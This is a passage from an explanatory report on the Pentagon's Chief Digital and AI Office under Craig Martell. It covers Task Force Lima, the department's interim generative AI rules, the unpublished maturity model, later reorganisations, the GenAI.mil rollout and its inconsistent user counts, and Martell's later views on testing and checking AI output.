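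The CDAO led the task force through its Algorithmic Warfare Directorate, and the offices for policy, research, purchasing, intelligence and information technology took part. The mission commander was Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who described himself at the event transcribed in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024) as a Navy logistics officer with nearly 30 years' service. Hicks's memo gave no end date, but DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases* reported an 18-month plan. Lugo had a core team of about 15 and close to 500 contacts elsewhere. He could not issue policy; his team made recommendations, and the CDAO's leaders decided what to do with them.

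The work had three phases. In the "learn" phase, the team asked the whole department what it was doing or wanted to do with generative AI. In the "accelerate" phase, it would work with units that had already begun, and in the "guide" phase, it would turn the results into policy proposals.

By 30 November 2023 the department's components had submitted 184 use cases. Hicks had described them that month as over 180 "instances" where the tools could add value with oversight. That somewhat overstated what was known, because the task force was still reviewing them. She also said most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles for AI.

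The CDAO's briefing that day described one use in detail. A planning staff has to update a war plan whose long annexes take a great deal of time to review by hand. The officers scan their paper documents and load them into a language model along with current data. A logistics officer asks repeated questions about fuel consumption under the preferred plan, and the model drafts summaries that cite the source documents. The planners then check the drafts closely. The briefing listed the main risks as misread data, output that contradicts military doctrine, and users who assume the model knows the subject. Martell had a similar use in mind, in which experts apply a model to material they already understand.

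### Interim rules and the problem of secrets

The task force's first product was interim guidance, which the CDAO issued to the department in late 2023 but did not publish. A spokesperson summarised it for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance 'delves into the risks' of generative AI*:

- Components should document the risks of each use and decide which are acceptable, instead of banning the tools outright.
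- Staff may enter only material approved for public release into publicly available tools.
- Staff remain accountable for decisions they make with AI's help, and should verify all output.
- Authors should preferably label documents they wrote with such tools.

The armed services could be stricter. The Space Force temporarily stopped its staff from using web-based tools such as ChatGPT, citing data security, and Lugo said he would have had no reason to try to change that. This fit Martell's preference for leaving decisions to the services.

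Secrets were harder to handle because a language model can combine harmless facts from maintenance manuals, publications and stray remarks into something the military would want to classify, such as where a unit will be and when. Analysts could always do this, but a model can do it much faster and with far more material. It may also invent the result, so officials cannot tell whether a secret has leaked. Lugo said in DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing 'classification guide' for large language models* (2024) that he was writing a classification guide for such cases and needed it before he could declare "mission complete". When the task force closed ten months later, the CDAO still listed "classification by aggregation" as a subject for further research.

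### The maturity model that did not appear

Martell told Congress in March 2024 that the task force was building a "maturity model" to close the gap between the science and the marketing. The idea came from the scale for self-driving cars, which runs from zero (fully manual) to five (never needs a driver). Martell liked that scale because companies had claimed level five when they were at level three. Breaking Defense's *'Useful' or 'dangerous'* (2024) presented this remark as being about generative AI, but in the official transcript he appears to be talking about cars.

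The CDAO had asked companies for ideas by 7 December 2023, and it discussed the more than 35 proposals it received at a full-day session in February. Bill Streilein, the office's chief technology officer, said version 1.0 of the maturity model would come out at the end of June 2024. It would have five levels, based on how far a language model handles accuracy and completeness by itself, and would include datasets for testing models and a process for fitting them into people's work. In GovCon Wire's *CDAO's William Streilein Talks Upcoming LLM Maturity Model* (2024), he said people could still use a model with a low rating, and the rating would show how much a person had to verify.

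A language model may be good at summarising and poor at analysis, which is a weakness in the comparison with cars. Lugo had allowed for this by comparing each task to a road condition, so that the same model could be mature enough for one task and not for another. Rating each task separately is more accurate than giving a model a single grade, but it requires far more testing, and companies release new models all the time.

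Lugo later said the office was working to release a first version for comment "within the next month", according to an undated report by Inside Defense. The CDAO does not appear to have published it. Its summary of the task force's work, released that December, does not mention a maturity model.

The office published a toolkit for generative AI on 11 December 2024. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes 33 additional tools for dealing with the technology's risks and a screening guide that helps users decide whether they need generative AI. The toolkit is useful to a project manager, but it does not rate models, so a buyer still had no official scale for checking a vendor's claims.

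### Findings and closure

Martell left in April 2024, and his successor, Radha Plumb, closed the task force on 11 December, 16 months after it began. She explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* that it had analysed hundreds of tasks and sorted them into 15 areas, some for warfighting and some for administration. The department released only the executive summary of the final report.

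The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) reports widespread opportunities for generative AI but repeats much of Martell's caution. It says that hallucinations, security flaws and limited testing methods restricted where the department could use the technology, and advises leaders to deploy it only where it is well suited. It gives equal weight to practical problems. Even the most advanced trials lacked computing power, and the rules for buying hardware and approving software on military networks were too slow for products that changed so quickly.

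It mainly recommended continuing trials, with testers embedded in them, and relying on commercial models except where these fell short of military needs. It also recommended expanding the department's own secure chatbots so that staff would not paste sensitive material into public ones.

The summary named the CDAO as the lead for all eight efforts it listed, with other offices in support, although it proposed to spread the task force's remaining work across several offices. Some of the task force's leaders joined the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which Plumb set up the same day to carry out the recommendations.

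### How his doubts have held up

Martell was wrong about how far language models' reasoning would go. In July 2025, 15 months after he left, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of their models had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The competition is for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and every answer has to be a full proof, which takes the kind of reasoning that Martell dismissed as hype.

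His rule about checking holds up much better. Expert graders could read the models' proofs and tell whether each step followed from the last. Mathematicians can also write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematics suits AI partly because an expert or a machine can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

Ordinary facts have no such checker. If someone asks a chatbot how to vote, no program can prove the answer right, and the answer will sound just as convincing if the polling place has moved or the deadline has passed. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of such questions wrong.

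At that rate it would give 1,000 wrong answers in 100,000, while Martell's standard for the soldier allowed one. Voting is a different subject from connecting equipment, but a voter faces the problem he described. She can confirm her polling place on an official website in a minute or two, and if she has to do that anyway, the chatbot saves her no time.

### Human control of weapons

Martell applied the same test to autonomous weapons. In late 2023, SecurityWeek's interviewer suggested that people would end up only supervising such weapons, able to abort a mission but rarely interfering. Martell answered that the military trains with a technology "until we develop a justified confidence", which means learning when it works and when it might not. He said he trusted his car's adaptive cruise control but did not use its lane-keeping, which he thought was "terrible", and told the interviewer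 to "extrapolate that to the military."

The interviewer asked Martell whether computer vision could tell friend from foe well enough for drones flying beside fighter jets. He called it "an empirical question" and said the military should decide how precise the system had to be for that use, and then test it.

This is a reasonable way to decide whether a weapon works, but it doesn't settle whether a person should approve each strike even when the weapon is reliable. The car is also easier to judge this way, because a driver uses it on much the same roads every day, while Martell himself expected models to degrade once a war began.

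The Washington Times (2024) reported on 22 March that Martell had previously told the paper it was no longer always possible to keep a human in the loop. The paper paraphrased the remark and did not date it. The remark is compatible with the department's policy as Aditi Kumar, deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, had described it in February. The Washington Times quoted her as saying that the policy required "human judgment in the deployment of these weapons systems", though various weapons no longer needed a person in the loop.

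At the hearing on 22 March 2024, Representative Pat Fallon asked Martell about autonomous aircraft, which Fallon hoped would reduce American losses in a war with China. Martell replied, "I think they are going to be extremely important." His office was building a test environment for Replicator, the Pentagon's programme to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. Companies would test their software there on government data, in scenarios that his office would supply.

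## What happened to the office and to Martell after he left?

Martell probably left on 15 April 2024, the date given in the record of his last hearing and in DefenseScoop's *Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first-ever Chief Digital and AI Officer, to depart*, though some biographies give 31 March. His successor, Radha Plumb, took the title on 8 April, according to GovCIO's *Defense Department Names New Chief AI Officer*, so he apparently stayed for another week.

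He gave no personal reason for leaving. In his statement to DefenseScoop, he said Hicks had hired him to "stand up" the office, which they had agreed meant creating a strategy, roadmaps for delivering it and a structure to support them. He considered all three done, but they were preparations, and the work on monitoring AI models in use had barely begun.

### Plumb and the Rapid Capabilities Cell

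Plumb had been deputy under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, so she knew the department's purchasing system from the inside, which Martell had not. She had also attended senior meetings with him for a year. At first she mostly continued his approach. Clark (2024) reported in *DOD's AI Chief Aims to Build on Long Strides* that she wanted to mature and sustain what the office had started, and that she counted its expectations for looking after data among its successes.

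Plumb's main addition was the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which she launched on 11 December 2024, the day she closed Task Force Lima. The CDAO ran it with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies. Janes reported that she called the unit "the front door" for companies of all sizes. Martell had admitted that two firms did most of the CJADC2 work, so it was worth making room for more companies.

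The cell had $100 million for the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. About $35 million of it went to four generative AI pilots, two for warfighting and two for administration, according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*. NextGenDefense reported that about $40 million more would pay companies to propose uses and solutions. That leaves about $25 million for everything else.

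The pilots were based on uses that Task Force Lima had identified. Plumb told Breaking Defense that the task force had looked at work such as decision support for commanders, financial management and healthcare information. Teams would run the pilots in 90-day rounds, partly through the GIDE exercises, and the cell set no date for putting a tool into service until the tool had proved useful.

This is close to what Martell wanted, because one use is tested at a time among the people who would rely on it. The money went straight to the top layer of his pyramid, but Plumb also said at the launch that the department had a "tremendous amount of data that has to be integrated". She left in January 2025, before the first 90-day round could have ended.

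### A thinner office under a new boss

The office then had no permanent chief until April 2025, when Douglas Matty took over. Matty left that December, and Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector, replaced him in January 2026 and still runs the office.

Many of Martell's senior people left in early 2025. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* listed among the departures Matt Strohmeyer, who led the GIDE experiments, and the deputies for mission analytics and for advanced command and control. The acting head of acquisitions had also left, as had the director of the Defense Digital Service and her team. The office had not publicly named replacements for them or for the people in charge of Advana and algorithmic warfare.

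One official told DefenseScoop that the organisation was "clearly in crisis". A defense official responded that many of the changes matched staff to the office's functions and that the departures showed the quality of the people it had attracted. The office would not say how many had left. Some left under the Trump administration's programme to shrink the federal workforce and others by choice, so the losses do not solely reflect problems at the office. But CJADC2 depended on people who could get data owners, engineers and commanders to work together, and new hires would need time to build those relationships.

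On 14 August 2025 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, moved the office again. Its chief, who had reported directly to him, would now report to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg's memo presented the move as a way to carry out the White House's plan for more AI in the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

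Some former officials feared that moving the office under R&D would look like a demotion, Freedberg reported in *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*. A defense official told him that the move would add no layers of review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) called it a demotion and warned that it could put the president's AI plans at risk. Martell was cautiously optimistic and thought the change could bring economies of scale, according to CEOInterviews' *Craig Martell on AI policy*, a profile compiled from his public remarks.

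The critics have the stronger argument about the chief's dealings with the armed services. The chief's formal power over them was always weak, and reporting directly to the department's second-ranking official partly made up for that. Michael can coordinate research and deployment, which Hicks had deliberately split between two offices, but the chief's disputes with the Army or Navy must now go through him before they reach that official.

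In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, went further and put six innovation bodies under Michael, including the CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit. Mike Brown, who once ran that unit, thought the change was overdue. "We kind of had 1,000 flowers bloom, and it became confusing," he said in *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article. Hicks had merged four offices in 2022 to address much the same confusion.

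### Speed as the measure

Feinberg had given Michael 60 days to write a new AI strategy. In December, Vincent (2025) reported in *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* that the department planned to supply commercial AI directly to users in three categories of work.

Hegseth described the new approach in a January 2026 speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters, published in an official Air University report. "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said. Stanley had 30 days to define measures of how fast the department's leading AI projects were reaching users, and then had to report on them at least monthly. Hegseth also created a "barrier removal SWAT team", which could waive any requirement not set by law and refer other delays to the deputy secretary. He said the department would now treat barriers to data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation as "operational risks".

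Martell had also wanted faster contracts and less hoarding of data, but he paired speed with evidence about whether a tool worked. Listing testing among the barriers is the clearest break with his approach. A waiver might harmlessly remove duplicate paperwork, but the team granting waivers has orders to speed things up, so it has little reason to defend a slow test that would have found a fault.

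### A chatbot for everyone

The largest change for most staff came in December 2025, when the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives troops, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial language models. It started with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was added, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

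Within two months, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their standard AI system, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. One was the Space Force, which in 2023 had told its staff to stop using such tools.

Explaining the growth in June, Michael said that before the launch people did not know where to find AI or what they could use it for, and "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that", DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Task Force Lima had started by collecting proposed uses and weighing the risks of each, whereas with GenAI.mil, staff get the tool first and find the uses themselves.

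Still, GenAI.mil follows the task force's advice to rely on commercial models and expand secure chatbots, but it drops the judgment about each use. Security testing can show that a chatbot protects what people type into it, but a secure chatbot can still invent a regulation. That matters when officials encourage staff to use it to write reports to Congress, as Hale (2026) described in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Martell would accept a first draft from a model if the official who signed the report knew the subject well enough to correct it.

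Staff are also building agents, programs that carry out a series of steps for a user. The CDAO (2026) announced that they had deployed hundreds of thousands by June. An agent is harder to check than a draft because an early mistake can affect every later step, and the user may see only the result.

The department has published several inconsistent counts of users. The last rows come from *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

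| Date in 2026 | What officials counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Unique users so far | over 1 million | DefenseScoop |
| 12 June | People "using AI every day" | 1.5 million | DefenseScoop |
| Late June | Personnel who had ever used it | over 1.6 million | CDAO |
| 22 September | Personnel who had ever used it | 1.7 million | Harper |
| 22 September | People using it nearly every day | about 500,000 | Harper |
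| 24 September | Users in one week | over 2 million | Graham |

Unless the officials were counting different things, two million people cannot have used the platform in a week when only 1.7 million had ever tried it. Michael's figure for daily use is also three times the half a million that his deputy, James Mazol, gave in September. Mazol's figure is probably the most useful, since it separates regular users from people who logged in once. It is still a big rise from the about 80,000 people who used generative AI before, often on models built in-house.

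Mazol said the models would go onto the secret and top-secret networks next. That should help planners who work mostly with classified material. It does less to address Task Force Lima's worry that a model could combine harmless facts into a secret, because that can happen on the unclassified network, where most of the users are.

Stanley is scared of running out of computing power, whereas Martell had feared what people might do with ChatGPT. Stanley told the September conference that models should be "fit for purpose" and the right size for the job, Harper reported. This sounds like Martell's advice to match the tool to the task, although Stanley's stated reason was cost.

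Advana's fate is less clear. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Feinberg's 2025 memo gave Michael 120 days to recommend "a path forward" for it and for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining military data. By June 2026 the CDAO was moving GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching department policies, to GenAI.mil from the War Data Platform, which is probably Advana's successor, at least in part. The move lets people use a chatbot to search documents the department had already organised, which fits Martell's data-first approach quite well.

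### Cohesity and Lockheed Martin

Martell went to Cohesity, a company that protects and manages other organisations' data. He joined as chief technology officer in May 2024, according to StorageNewsletter's *Lockheed Martin Appoints New Chief Technology Officer*, and became chief AI officer after Cohesity merged with Veritas's data protection business that December.

Lockheed Martin then hired him as vice president and chief technology officer, starting on 23 June 2025 (Lockheed Martin, 2025). He appears to still hold the post, and the Council on Competitiveness' *Craig H. Martell* lists him in it. His job covers the company's technology strategy, its spending on internal research and its international laboratories. The job is with a contractor, and in 2024 he had proposed that the government should pay contractors for access to data.

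### What he has said since

Martell's account of AI has hardly changed. In a September 2025 panel discussion, published in Schick's *AI is not Magical Pixie Dust*, he again called AI "statistics at scale" and suggested dropping the term "artificial intelligence". He said many AI systems were just linear regression, the method of fitting a line to data, with a lot of variables.

Martell again warned that a war can make a model's training data out of date, giving the example of a road detector that fails once bombs have cratered the roads. Colonel Arnel David, who led NATO's adoption of Maven, said it took six months. Martell gave the credit to David's work in putting everyone's data in the right place and format, rather than to the software.

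Martell also described more fully how people and machines should work together. He had seen Maven in use and said a judgment from it might be 60% correct but arrived much faster than a person's. In his account, an analyst corrects that judgment, the result goes to another system, and another expert corrects that system's output.

As with written drafts, the time saved depends on how long checking takes. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to identify the object in an image, so 100 images take 500 minutes. The machine labels all 100 and gets 60 right. If the analyst checks each label in one minute and redoes the 40 wrong ones from scratch, the job takes 100 + 200 = 300 minutes. If each check takes three minutes, the job takes 500 minutes and the machine saves no time. Both totals also depend on the analyst catching every error, which is hard to keep up for hours when most of the labels look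 plausible.

Martell was most forceful about speed. He said defense startups were quick at things for which a 70 or 80% solution would do, and that Lockheed should get better at those. But he said some weapons have to be right from the start, such as a mortar fired between a hospital and a school, where a 70% chance of landing on target isn't enough. The argument suits an established manufacturer that competes with startups, though he had asked for "five nines" of correctness before he worked for one.

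He also wanted to reform how the department buys technology, which he thought often kept good technology from the troops. He and Hegseth agree on this.

In January 2026, days after Hegseth's speech, Martell told an aerospace conference in Orlando that the department was "right in pushing hard for AI", Aerospace America reported. He still insisted that AI involved "no thinking" and "no cognition". He said this six months after the Mathematical Olympiad results, and describing how models learn does not show what they can do.

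At the Pentagon, Martell wanted officials to decide how accurate a tool must be for each job, and he wanted contracts to require monitoring. In Orlando, he put more of the responsibility for testing models on the companies that sell them. He said industry had "punted the evaluation" to its customers, and that nobody would deliver an F-35, which Lockheed makes, and leave the buyer to find out whether it worked. Marjorie Censer reported that he thought Hegseth's push was valuable because it would make industry better at working out when and where AI is useful.

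The comparison with the F-35 is imperfect because Lockheed knows what the aircraft is for, while the maker of a general chatbot cannot test it on every task that half a million regular users will think of. Martell partly allowed for this when he said that the department's own people also needed training to evaluate the tools.
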